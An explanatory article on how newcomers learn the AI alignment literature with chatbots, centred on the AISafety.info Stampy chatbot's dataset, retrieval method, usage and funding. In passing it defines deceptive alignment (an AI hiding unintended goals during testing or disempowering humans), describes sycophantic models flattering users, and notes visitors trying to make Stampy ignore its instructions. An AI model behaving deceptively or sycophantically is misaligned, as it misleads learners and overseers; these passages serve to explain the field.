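# Learning the AI alignment literature with language-model tutors and chatbots

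## Why do newcomers to AI alignment turn to chatbots?

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Alan Turing raised its central worry in 1951, when he suggested that thinking machines might one day take control, as Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) recount in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. The phrase "AI alignment" came into use only around 2016. Many people who enter the field teach themselves much of it from papers, forum posts and company reports.

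Since 2023, newcomers to AI alignment have used language models, programs that write text in reply to a question, to help them learn the field's literature. Some use a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Others use a dedicated alignment chatbot, which answers questions about AI alignment, usually from a chosen set of documents. The reading they would otherwise have to do helps explain the appeal.

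### A scattered literature

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines alignment in the usual way, as the effort to build AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values. It also notes that researchers in the field share a goal but have no common method. Mathematicians, machine-learning engineers and philosophers all contribute, and they publish in different places.

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues tried to collect the whole alignment literature. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, 707 papers from arXiv (a server where scientists post papers, often before peer review), 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 other manuscripts and 23 books. The arXiv papers make up about 12 percent of the total. Theoretical work tended to appear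 on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv, so a student who searches only where a university course would send them finds different work from one who reads the forum. Neither sees the notes researchers share privately or their arguments over instant messages.

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018, and its founders said one of its purposes was to onboard new researchers, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*. Many of its contributors also write on LessWrong, a larger forum about reasoning and AI. Kirchner and colleagues collected more than 28,000 LessWrong posts merely as a comparison set.

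Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 and more than 400 by 2022, and the field has kept growing since. The best recent survey is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas, up from about 300 links in the 2024 edition and 200 in 2023. The editors say part of that rise comes from searching harder, and they estimate that the field grows by around 20 percent a year. They spent only about two hours on each entry and left out most work on policy and misuse, but still warned readers that the result was too long to read.

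### Words that change their meaning

Beginners in alignment face a large literature, though medicine and physics have far more papers. They also meet terms that different authors use for different things, including "alignment" itself.

Jha and colleagues find three ideals behind the phrase "AI alignment". The first is task reliability, which means that a system does what its developers or users want. The second is social judiciousness, which counts a system as misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. The third is takeover avoidance, which means that future systems far more capable than today's should not pursue their own goals against human interests. These ideals can conflict. A researcher who cares about reliability will consider a model better aligned if it makes fewer false statements, while one who fears takeover may object to the same change because it makes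 the model more competent without improving its goals. Researchers seldom say in their papers which ideal they mean. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found that the definitions, where given, were "diverse and often shallow".

Technical terms have the same problem. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets three conditions for deceptive alignment: a system pursues a long-term goal different from the one people want, knows that the goal differs, and deliberately disempowers humans to achieve it. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) requires only that a system develop goals its designers did not intend and strategically act as if aligned during testing or monitoring. A model that hides unintended goals during tests but never tries to disempower anyone meets only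 the second definition. A learner who has read one of these papers will misread the other, probably without noticing.

The term "inner alignment" has confused even people who know the field well. Outer alignment means, roughly, that developers train a system on the right objective, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term, published *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* to settle the usage, but a reader replied that they usually used the terms differently and preferred not to draw the lines so sharply. *Levels of goals and alignment* describes how its writer asked "what do you mean by inner alignment" in every conversation, thought the matter was finally clear, and then got lost again on meeting a separate distinction between alignment and robustness.

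Even the field's best-known example, the AI that turns the world into paperclips, has been interpreted in two ways. Many readers took it to be about people giving a machine the wrong instruction, which is a failure of outer alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, has since explained that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which the machine ends up with an arbitrary goal that nobody gave it. *Alignment is not that hard*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both interpretations. Many pages still give the older one without mentioning the correction.

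### What a newcomer needs

A beginner therefore needs definitions and needs to know whose they are. They also need an overview of the main positions, a reading order, replies to their objections, and some sense of which work is current.

The existing guides meet these needs unevenly. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* page collects more than seventy introductory posts, dated from 2016 to 2026 and not sorted by date or difficulty. A question-and-answer introduction from 2016 comes second, and the parts of a three-part course, numbered 0 to 2, appear in reverse order. The page includes both well-regarded surveys and posts with negative vote scores. When Akash published *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, a grateful reader replied with half a dozen more lists. Such lists are useful to readers who already know what they are looking for.

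Of these needs, staying current is the hardest to meet by reading alone. For example, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 44 works under sparse coding, a family of techniques that tries to separate a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. Few other headings have as many. But the review also lists a Google DeepMind report from the same year with negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main technique of this kind, in which the company's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority. A student who found ten of the 44 papers through a search engine could easily decide to start there, because they wouldn't learn of that change from an older paper's page. Arb Research's editors do keep a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but they also reorganised their whole scheme of categories between 2024 and 2025, so the two years' categories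 don't match.

Newcomers can ask a chatbot for help with all of this in one place. It can define a term, compare two authors, suggest ten papers in order, and rephrase an explanation for someone who has never studied machine learning. It will also respond seriously to an objection at any hour. Beginners often hesitate to ask basic questions in front of experts, and the forums have run threads to make them feel welcome, but with a chatbot they can ask in private. The value of the answers depends on how the program produces them.

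### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. A 300-word answer takes about 400 such steps.

Developers set the function's internal numbers, its parameters, by training. They run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Later they adjust the model again to favor replies that human raters preferred and solutions that a program can check.

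This procedure makes the model reproduce what many texts agree on, so its account of a famous idea is often right. But the basic step doesn't check the output against the world. Suppose a learner asks who first made an argument that only two obscure forum posts discuss. The model's parameters hold little information about the answer but a lot about what such answers look like, including plausible surnames, years and titles. Each token is likely given the ones before it, but the finished sentence may describe something that doesn't exist. A false statement that a language model presents as true is called a hallucination, and a reference to a nonexistent work is called an invented citation. Both are as fluent as accurate text, so readers can't detect them from the style.

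Arb Research's own map seems to contain an example. Under the 2025 review, a commenter writing on behalf of AE Studio reported that the three titles in an entry covering the company's work did not exist, although the links beside them led to real works. The entry also cited a critique that the commenter could not find, and its web address was plainly an unfilled template. The commenter suspected a language model. Arb Research's editors said they had written the review themselves and used language models only for narrow jobs, including extracting the details of papers, sorting links and final formatting. Extraction is the most likely source of such an error, though that is a guess. The editors had checked their output closely and asked some fifty researchers for quick reviews, so a beginner would have had little chance of catching an error that they missed.

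Besides its parameters, a model can draw on the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can take as input at one time. The window holds the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any documents the user adds. Some models accept about a million tokens, or several long books, which is still little compared with the literature. The full collection of Kirchner and colleagues, including comparison texts, came to 89 million tokens in 2022, so a person or a program has to choose what to include.

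Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, is a problem for learners even when every sentence the model writes is true. It arises at least partly from training on human preferences, since raters like to hear that they are right. A sycophantic model does worst when asked to check the user's own view, as when a student writes out their understanding of inner alignment and asks "is this correct?"

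Framing is the choice of which problems, terms and arguments an answer presents as central. A model asked what AI alignment is might describe only avoiding an AI takeover, or only making assistants follow instructions. Either answer may be accurate, but it leaves the learner with one school's picture of the subject and no reason to ask about the others.

### Three ways of studying

The simplest way to study with a language model is to ask a general assistant a question and have it answer only from what it learned in training. This takes no preparation and works tolerably well for widely discussed ideas. It is weakest on obscure posts and on anything published after the model's training data ends. The learner also has no sources to open except references the model generates in the same way.

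More careful learners may paste in a paper and ask about its third section, or switch on web search so that the assistant looks for pages before it answers. The model then has the relevant text in its context window, and the learner can compare the reply with the original. But a document alone doesn't show how the field regards it. An assistant given only Hubinger's post may well present his definitions as if everyone in the field used them, and an assistant with web search relies on results that favor popular or well-indexed pages.

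The builders of a dedicated alignment chatbot choose its sources in advance. These chatbots generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a fixed collection and the language model writes its answer from them. The best-known is run by AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI risk. In *AI Safety Chatbot*, the site's team wrote that they hoped to tailor explanations to each user's needs and technical level, and warned that the prototype could give inaccurate answers despite its citations. A specialised collection can include forum posts that a general search would miss, but it also reflects its builders' judgement of what belongs to the field and becomes outdated if they stop adding to it.

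These categories overlap. A general assistant with web search may retrieve pages from AISafety.info, and a user can upload a private library to a general assistant and get something close to a dedicated chatbot. Still, results for one setup may not hold for another. For example, a model's performance when answering from memory is weak evidence of how well it answers when given the paper.

### Speed, truth and the ability to do research

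People who argue about whether chatbots help newcomers often have different benefits in mind. One is speed, which means reaching a given level of understanding in fewer hours. Another is learning material that is true and reasonably balanced between the field's competing schools. A third is onboarding, which means being able to choose a sensible problem, run an experiment or find the flaw in an argument afterwards.

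Success on one of these is poor evidence of success on the others. A student might master a tidy account of deceptive alignment in an evening, but take it from a single paper and not know that other authors mean something else by the term. Another might define every term correctly and have no idea which open question deserves six months of work. Speed could even work against ability, if the chatbot saves the hours in which a reader would have learned to follow a difficult argument unaided.

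No controlled trial seems to have measured the effects of chatbot tutors on people learning alignment, so most of the evidence comes from students of other subjects. Examiners in those subjects usually have an answer key, but a term like "deceptive alignment" has more than one definition, so an examiner would first have to decide which to mark as right.

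## How does the AISafety.info chatbot work, and who has used it?

The AISafety.info chatbot is called Stampy. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, started the site and runs it with a mostly volunteer team. In its 2023 funding request, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team said it had about three hundred answers online and hundreds more in progress, edited by volunteers and small groups of paid writers.

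Those answers covered the most common questions. The team wanted a chatbot for the many uncommon questions visitors also ask, because no group of writers could answer them all in advance.

### A bounty for answering bad arguments

In early 2023, Stampy's software used a language model only for search. A visitor typed a question, and the software looked for written answers close to it in meaning. The team planned to have the software generate text later, probably with a model that outside researchers would fine-tune on alignment writing.

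Around that time ArthurB, a LessWrong user, offered $5,000 for the best alignment chatbot built by the end of March. He gave his reasons in *Speed running everyone through the bad alignement bingo*. Many people were hearing for the first time that AI might destroy humanity, and they kept making the same poor arguments. He thought few of them would read the long essay collections on LessWrong. They might read a list of common objections with replies, but he thought a chatbot could do better.

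One reader would have preferred carefully edited replies over "even a somewhat good chatbot". ArthurB himself asked whether the project could make things worse, but dismissed the question as overthinking. Another reader called that attitude unreasonable.

ArthurB also wanted the bot to use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) with an ordinary language model, which he thought made extra training unnecessary. One reader had tried a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky on Character.ai, a site for talking to imitations of people, and asked it three times which goal the most likely dangerous AI would have. It answered once that the AI would maximise something abstract such as happiness, once that it would aim to kill everyone, and once that it might try to get smarter or copy itself. ArthurB expected a bot that answered from documents to fail differently, perhaps giving irrelevant answers but seldom contradicting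 what people on the forum generally believe.

Three students at McGill University built AlignmentSearch in response to the offer. They thought it answered far better than ChatGPT alone and at least as well as GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, but they reported no test. ArthurB gave the money instead to a user named laserfiche and described that entry as the only one, although comments under his offer link to at least three others, including an early prototype from the Stampy team.

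*AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), slides for a 13 April talk, lists five such bots, all built at about the same time. The presenters wanted a chatbot that avoided hallucinations, cited sources readers could check, used little jargon and allowed follow-up questions. AlignmentSearch became the foundation of Stampy's chatbot, according to *Volunteer projects*, a list on the separate site AISafety.com of projects that need help. The AISafety.info team released its prototype in December 2023.

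### The documents it searches

Stampy's chatbot searches the Alignment Research Dataset. Kirchner and colleagues built the original version of the dataset at the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers carry out research projects. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, they reported that a classifier they had trained (a program that sorts texts into categories) could identify relevant articles missing from that version.

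Stampy's volunteers later took on a copy and reworked it. Their page for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, gives a total of 14,271 entries. These include:

- relevant papers from arXiv;
- posts from the Alignment Forum, and selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum;
- whole blogs and company research pages, among them those of DeepMind, OpenAI and Gwern Branwen;
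- the reading list of a well-known introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals;
- YouTube playlists and channels, including Miles's own;
- Stampy's human-written answers.

By file size, a rough measure of content, arXiv papers make up about 27 percent of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, and posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong together make up about 31 percent. The site's own answers, which its editors wrote for beginners, make up about 0.2 percent. A search that treats all text alike will therefore mostly find passages written for researchers.

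The students who built AlignmentSearch excluded LessWrong posts with negative karma (the forum's score of readers' votes) so that the chatbot would be less likely to repeat foolish claims. They kept the rest of LessWrong, including posts unrelated to AI, because they found it handy to describe a cognitive bias to the chatbot and get its name. Their data came to 1.2 gigabytes. Stampy's volunteers preferred quality to quantity, and their version is less than half that size. Anyone can suggest a source to them.

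Karma is a crude filter because it removes posts that forum readers disliked, whether the posts were wrong or just unpopular. It also doesn't filter papers, blogs or videos, which have no karma. The dataset's maintainers warn that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk, so the selection may also skew a learner's view of the field.

The dataset contains no comments. Someone working on the scraper, the program that collects the texts, mentioned this under the 2026 post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* and described fixing it as a major task still to do. The omission matters because people in this field so often dispute definitions in the replies. If the dataset includes Evan Hubinger's post on inner alignment but not the comments, the chatbot can't retrieve the reader's objection to his usage.

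### Cutting texts into chunks

The scraper copies articles from these sites, separates the text from the rest of the page and stores it in a database. It also checks that details such as the author and date are in a valid form. Other software then cuts each text into short chunks of roughly equal length.

AlignmentSearch used chunks of about 220 tokens, or 165 words, with a little padding. At that length, the current dataset would yield roughly half a million chunks.

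The chunks are short because a program then turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings are the same length however long the text is, so the embedding of a 10,000-word post on five subjects has to represent all five, and it may not be close to the embedding of a question about any of them. A chunk usually deals with one subject. Short chunks also let the software fit passages from several works into the model's context window. Context windows were small in 2023, and the McGill students said that source material took up so much of theirs that a full chatbot experience would never be possible.

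The drawback is that a chunk can lose its context. Suppose an author spends three paragraphs describing a view fairly before explaining why it is wrong. A chunk from the second paragraph will look like an argument for the view. Padding helps only if the criticism starts within a sentence or two of the chunk.

AlignmentSearch stored the author's name and the title in every chunk so that searches about a person's views can find that person's own posts. People rarely mention their own names in what they write, so without the names, a search for "What is Paul Christiano's view on interpretability research?" would tend to find passages in which other people discuss Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

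### Finding the nearest passages

The same embedding model has to process both the chunks and the visitor's question. AlignmentSearch used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which represents any text as 1,536 numbers. Embedding the whole 1.2 gigabytes cost the three students about $50. OpenAI had recently cut its prices, and the students estimated that the new model cost about one five-hundredth as much as its predecessor. Without that cut, they probably would not have embedded all of LessWrong for a $5,000 prize.

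An embedding model learns its numbers from large amounts of text, and it places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a chunk with embedding c, each a list of n numbers, it is

cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (|q| × |c|)

where |q| is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and |c| is the length of c. The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

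A user might ask the chatbot, "What is instrumental convergence?" Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of 1,536 and that the question's embedding was (2, 1, 2). Its length would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The table compares this embedding with those of four chunks. The chunks and their numbers are made up.

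| Made-up chunk | Made-up embedding | Length | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Agents with many different goals would all want resources and would avoid shutdown | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 20 / 21 ≈ 0.95 |
| B: A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 / 9 ≈ 0.89 |
| C: This training method converges on a stable solution | (2, −2, 1) | 3 | 4 / 9 ≈ 0.44 |
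| D: Applications for the summer research camp are open | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0 / 9 = 0 |

For chunk A, the top of the fraction is 2×6 + 1×2 + 2×3 = 20, and the bottom is 3 × 7 = 21. A's length is more than twice the question's, but dividing by both lengths removes that difference, so the result depends only on direction.

Chunk C shows why the builders didn't rely on matching words. A simple keyword search might rank it above chunk A because it contains a form of "converge" and A doesn't. The embeddings rank A well ahead because its meaning is closer to the query.

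The software ranks the chunks by similarity and keeps the top few. If it keeps two here, it takes A and B. With half a million chunks, a specialised vector database does the ranking, usually without comparing the question with every chunk.

One weakness of this kind of search is that a question doesn't look much like its answer. The text closest to "What is instrumental convergence?" may be another person asking the same thing on a forum. The McGill students considered a remedy called HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings). A language model drafts an answer from memory, and the software searches with the draft's embedding instead of the question's. The draft can contain mistakes because it only needs to resemble the passages that the search should find.

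### From passages to an answer

The software then assembles a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt contains the retrieved chunks, the visitor's question, and instructions on how to arrange the answer and cite the sources. In the example, the prompt would contain chunks A and B, each with a label. The answer might define instrumental convergence as the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, and cite A after that sentence. The website turns the citation into a link to the original post.

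Each chunk in the database includes the details of its source, so the model doesn't have to recall a title or URL, which makes invented citations less likely. But the linked page may still not support the sentence that cites it.

Chunk B states the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Authors often discuss it alongside instrumental convergence, so the embeddings of the two ideas are close together. A model may blend them into one definition, and a beginner would not notice the error because the paragraph would be fluent and cite two real sources.

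Something similar happened in an early test of AlignmentSearch, when a LessWrong reader asked it why people think AI is an existential risk. The answer began with a self-improving superintelligence that turns humans into paper clips. It then cited the same source for the point that some people consider the problem too vague or unlikely, and moved on to the need for technical safety research. Each part was related to the question, but together they didn't explain to a newcomer why anyone is worried. The reader concluded that the bot had trouble with basic questions. One of the students agreed that it sometimes did, but said they saw fewer such errors with the full dataset.

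Follow-up questions need an extra step because their wording may not identify the topic. If a visitor reads the definition and then types "Why would it want that?", the embedding of those five words contains nothing specific to instrumental convergence, so a search with it could return irrelevant text. AlignmentSearch included the visitor's last four questions and its own previous answer in the next prompt. By 2024, Stampy's software instead summarised the conversation so far, which caused many faults.

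### Changes for beginners

The 2023 prototype offered answers at three levels of difficulty. The software uses the same source passages for all three and changes only the instructions in the prompt. A beginner who picks the easiest level gets simpler wording, but the answer may still draw on a technical paper even when the dataset contains a good introduction to the same idea.

The team also added a glossary. When the reader hovers over a technical term, such as Goodhart's law (roughly, a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming for it), a one-sentence definition appears. People wrote these definitions, so they should be more reliable than generated text. However, one sentence is too short to cover rival definitions, and it would be hard to write one for "deceptive alignment" that all the writers cited above would accept.

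The most important safeguard is probably the human-written answers. In the prototype, the model always wrote the initial answer, and the site then suggested related questions that an editor had already answered. A darker background marked the human text. According to a March 2026 copy of AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot now serves a human-written answer directly if one exists and generates an answer only if there isn't one.

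This depends on the software recognising that a written answer exists. In June 2024 a visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" by hand and got a generated reply, although the site had a human-written answer to that question. A contributor who saw the recording suggested matching questions by meaning. The team could do this by comparing the new question's embedding with those of all questions that already have written answers, and serving an existing answer if the two questions were similar enough. The threshold would have to be set carefully, because "What is instrumental convergence?" and "Is instrumental convergence wrong?" would have similar embeddings but need different answers. The help page suggests that the team has fixed the fault, though it may only describe how the chatbot is meant to work.

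### What visitors did with it

Before the chatbot's release, one of the site's organisers reported that AISafety.info had 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days. He added that the figure was of little use for judging the longer term. It also counts everyone who opened the site, so it doesn't show how many people later talked to the chatbot.

The best account of how people used the chatbot is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, a set of informal notes from 2024. The contributor who wrote them watched all the screen recordings involving the chatbot from early June to the beginning of August. Most of the early recordings showed developers testing their own work. The notes contain no totals, only words like "many" and "some".

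Many visitors scrolled around very briefly and left. Some clicked on a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer went on to another question, which was almost always another suggested one. The contributor took this as a sign of very casual interest.

A few visitors from outside the field asked sincere questions of their own. Someone in São Paulo wanted to know why a superintelligent AI so keen to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective. A visitor in Iowa asked whether anyone had considered maximising "non-zero sum-ness" as a principle for alignment, and had to rephrase the question a few times before getting a relevant reply. A game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice on a possible move into AI safety. Other people used the chatbot in Spanish and Chinese, apparently without difficulty.

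The team wanted a chatbot for questions like these, since a prepared list was unlikely to include the one from Iowa. The contributor found all the replies satisfactory, but this was one person's opinion, and the notes don't describe any check of the answers against their sources.

Some visitors were more interested in the chatbot than in alignment, and asked who had built it or tried to make it ignore its instructions. Casual attempts to do this failed, which the contributor credited to Claude, the Anthropic model that Stampy was then using.

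The recordings also showed several faults. A question about whether AI will kill everyone produced an error message. Another, about why people assume future systems will be much smarter than humans, got no reply within several minutes. References sometimes repeated the list of authors. When one visitor asked what was behind the chatbot, it named Claude but then continued with a question nobody had asked, about the risks of chatbots.

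The contributor traced most of the odd behaviour to the conversation summary, which was supposed to cover only the earlier exchanges but also included the visitor's latest question. As a result, replies often opened with "Based on the sources provided" when there were no sources. This is bad for learners, who may think the answer rests on documents when the model wrote it from memory. The contributor found a fix and hoped it would soon be in place.

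The recordings can't show whether anyone learned anything. Nobody tested the visitors before or after, and a person who read one answer carefully and left satisfied would look much like one who gave up. The mouse movements were also hard to interpret because some of the site's menus didn't appear in the recordings. The team said in reply to comments on the prototype that it logged everything, so it could probably count conversations and follow-up questions from those logs.

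### Money, model and data in 2026

The project has had more money for writing than for software. By its 2023 funding request, it had received about $46,000 from a funder it calls SHfHS and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for writing fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship but had not accepted a larger application to pay developers. The developers worked on the chatbot in their free time.

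By early 2026 the whole project was short of money. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, the team wrote that "Stampy is about to die" and asked for $40,000. The team normally spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 with a skeleton crew. A copy of the donation page for Stampy's AI Safety Info, the project's formal name, shows $375 from five supporters in February 2026. The total had reached $395 by May, enough to run the reduced operation for about two days. The project may have other income, since people can also donate outside this appeal.

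The team promised to finish an improved chatbot "that MIRI is happy with", referring to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. With more money, the team also hoped to make the chatbot "actually useful" as an aid to clear thinking, which suggests it thought the existing one was not. The team does not seem to have announced the improved version so far, though a small volunteer project could easily replace its chatbot without an announcement.

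The site was still running in March 2026. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves the home page text from 20 March, which invites visitors to ask Stampy questions and warns them to always verify its sources. Four days later, AISafety.com's list of volunteer projects still described AISafety.info as active and requested suggestions on its articles. *Your personalised AI Safety research feed* also includes an article by the site's writers from 26 February on representation theorems, a topic in decision theory. The appeal was still open in May, but it is unclear whether the project has continued since then.

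It is also unclear which language model the chatbot runs on today. The help page mentions only "an LLM" (a large language model). AlignmentSearch used ChatGPT, and the recordings from 2024 suggest the chatbot was using Claude by then. A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence, but the contributor who wrote the notes also treated Claude as the underlying model. The team may well have changed the model since 2024, because doing so takes little work in a system like this, where the documents and the search stay the same.

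The age of the documents is a bigger worry. In 2023 the team planned to add new articles to the dataset automatically. A copy of its file list on Hugging Face, apparently from August 2024, shows the latest uploads as nine months old, which would place them in late 2023. In 2026 the person working on the scraper wrote that the Hugging Face version was out of date and that they themselves were the main bottleneck. AISafety.com also lists the dataset as needing a maintainer.

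The chatbot searches its own database, which may be more recent than the public copy. But at least one user of the prototype noticed that it seemed to lack information about some current sites. If the database does end in late 2023, an answer about sparse autoencoders will rest on posts that predate Google DeepMind's negative results from 2025. All its links would still work, and the answer could be accurate about the field as of 2023.

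## Is a dedicated alignment chatbot still needed?

A dedicated alignment chatbot had a clearer advantage in 2023 than it does in 2026. A student who opens Stampy's chatbot now could just as easily open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which run newer models and can search the web.

### The case in 2023

In early 2023, ChatGPT answered from its training alone, which gave it little information about the forum posts where much alignment work appears. The McGill students gave it passages from this work and a specially written prompt. In *Introducing AlignmentSearch*, Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee (2023) thought the results were at least as good as those from GPT-4 and from Bing's chatbot, which could already search the web. This was only their impression, and because they added the passages and the prompt together, it is hard to tell how much the passages helped.

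The students expected readers to ask whether AlignmentSearch was "just Bing but worse". They replied that it was a very specialised Bing with a slightly weaker model, and that it excelled at finding passages about alignment. But their dataset stopped at June 2022, so AlignmentSearch couldn't find newer posts as Bing could. When they tried GPT-4 with their own search, they called the results remarkable, which suggests that a better model mattered even with the right documents.

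They wrote, "Our model isn't novel; our domain is," and predicted that others would build similar tools for blogs and software manuals. The big AI companies have since built search into their own assistants, so a dedicated bot's remaining advantage must come mostly from its documents and the people who maintain them.

### Good at code, bad at alignment

A year later, general assistants still disappointed at least one specialist. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment, reported in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) that language models were useful for programming because he could keep pointing out faults until the code worked. But he got "garbage" when he tried to discuss technical alignment with them.

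He thought the comparison was reasonably fair because both tasks turn an idea in ordinary language into a formal specification, either code or axioms. He thought the gap might be partly because models had seen much less mathematical philosophy than code, and partly because the philosophy is harder. He also complained that the models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he wrote and summarised it back to him, and that when they did reason step by step they were usually wrong. When he asked for papers on a niche topic, they usually invented them, and he often couldn't tell until he searched.

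This may be partly because conceptual alignment work is harder to evaluate than work that researchers can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, a distinction made in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* A programmer can discover bad code by running it, but a beginner has no equally quick way to discover that an explanation of inner alignment is wrong.

Demski's complaint is weak evidence that newcomers need a special tool. He had done no systematic experiments, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude before Claude 3, though he found Claude 3 somewhat better. He added in a footnote that language models help beginners more than experts, so they were probably much more useful to people just entering AI safety than to him. He also wondered whether he had simply noticed that he was a worse programmer than safety researcher.

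Some readers questioned other parts of Demski's argument. One pointed out that many people in AI safety spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning or mathematics, where general models do better. Some of Demski's trouble may have come from how he used the models. When a reader asked what prompt he used, he explained that he typed many pages of thoughts, occasionally pressed enter, and mostly skimmed or ignored the replies because they were bad. Another reader, who had never had success with long conversations, got good results by asking a single question, then rephrasing it and generating several answers.

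Another commenter thought the AISafety.info chatbot partly solved the shortage of training data, since it retrieves alignment articles. But someone on the project replied that the chatbot was still using GPT-3.5, though they expected it to switch to Claude 3 soon. So it had the specialist documents but ran on an older model than the ones Demski was complaining about, as can easily happen with a volunteer project.

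Demski wanted something more ambitious, a sort of AI safety wiki in the form of a language model. Researchers would highlight a faulty passage, choose or write a correction, and preview how it would change the model's later answers. He also wanted models to ask more questions. When his brother told Bing that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, Bing gave him a list of generic advice before he had finished explaining his specific idea.

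Models have become much better at mathematics and reasoning since then, and they can now look up a niche paper instead of guessing its title. Nobody seems to have repeated Demski's comparison using current models, so its results shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

### Assistants that look things up

A general assistant's web search works much like Stampy's retrieval, except that it turns the learner's question into one or more queries and searches the open web instead of a chosen collection.

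For a research report, the model reads the first search results, searches again for what is missing, and may continue for several minutes before writing a long answer. A newcomer could ask for the main definitions of deceptive alignment, with the author and year of each, and get a useful first overview of the disagreement.

Web search still misses some posts. One LessWrong user who wanted to question Claude about a set of posts found it "a bit hit and miss" and asked for a button to copy posts in a format suitable for a language model. The problem is worse for newcomers, because they don't know which posts the search should have found.

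### Tutors that ask questions first

Demski's brother would probably have done better with a study mode, in which the assistant asks questions and gives hints before it explains. OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT on 29 July 2025. Anthropic had released a similar Learning Mode for Claude that April, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*, and Google offers Guided Learning in Gemini.

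According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode ran at launch on custom system instructions, which the model receives along with the learner's messages. These instructions told the model to encourage participation and give feedback. OpenAI chose this method because it could change the instructions quickly, even though the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

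OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* describes the current version of study mode, which is available on every plan and with every ChatGPT model. Study mode may ask learners what they already know, where they got stuck or what they would try next. It can start with a simple explanation and add detail, quiz learners one question at a time, and work from uploaded notes or PDFs. It can also use earlier chats if memory is on. It still sometimes gives a direct answer, and OpenAI advises users who want hints to ask for them.

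ChatGPT's study mode doesn't work in Projects, which keep related chats and files together, or in GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customized for a particular purpose. A teacher could build an alignment GPT around twenty good papers, but students who wanted to use study mode would have to upload the papers to an ordinary chat.

Quizzing the student also doesn't solve the problem of rival definitions. If the student has learned the broader definition of deceptive alignment and the model uses Google DeepMind's narrower one, the model may "correct" an answer that was right by the student's source. Uploading the source should help, as long as the student knows the definition is disputed.

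### Notebooks of chosen papers

A notebook tool, such as Google's NotebookLM, the best known, answers from documents its user uploads. jrockwar, a LessWrong user, compared the uploaded sources to a "working memory". A learner could upload the two papers that define deceptive alignment differently, ask where they disagree, and check the reply against both.

These tools can hold far more text than AlignmentSearch could give its model. A NotebookLM team member, quoted on Willison's blog about language models (2024), said that the context window held about 1,500 words in summer 2022 and up to 1.5 million by November 2024, and that "various other tricks" let the tool effectively handle 25 million. That is only a little over a third of Kirchner and colleagues' full collection of roughly 67 million words, but a reading list for an introductory course would fit easily.

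With that much room, the software can often include whole papers, which avoids the loss of context that short chunks cause.

With notebook tools, the learner still has to choose the papers. Someone who leaves out an important negative result will get well-sourced answers that don't mention it. These tools suit people who already have a reading list, perhaps from a course or a mentor.

### Feeds for keeping up

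The Alignment Research Feed is a website with a personalised list of new work on AI safety. It gives the author and date of most items and a summary of a sentence or two. A copy from April 2026 listed 20 items, the newest from 20 April, which is more recent than anything in the public copy of the dataset behind Stampy.

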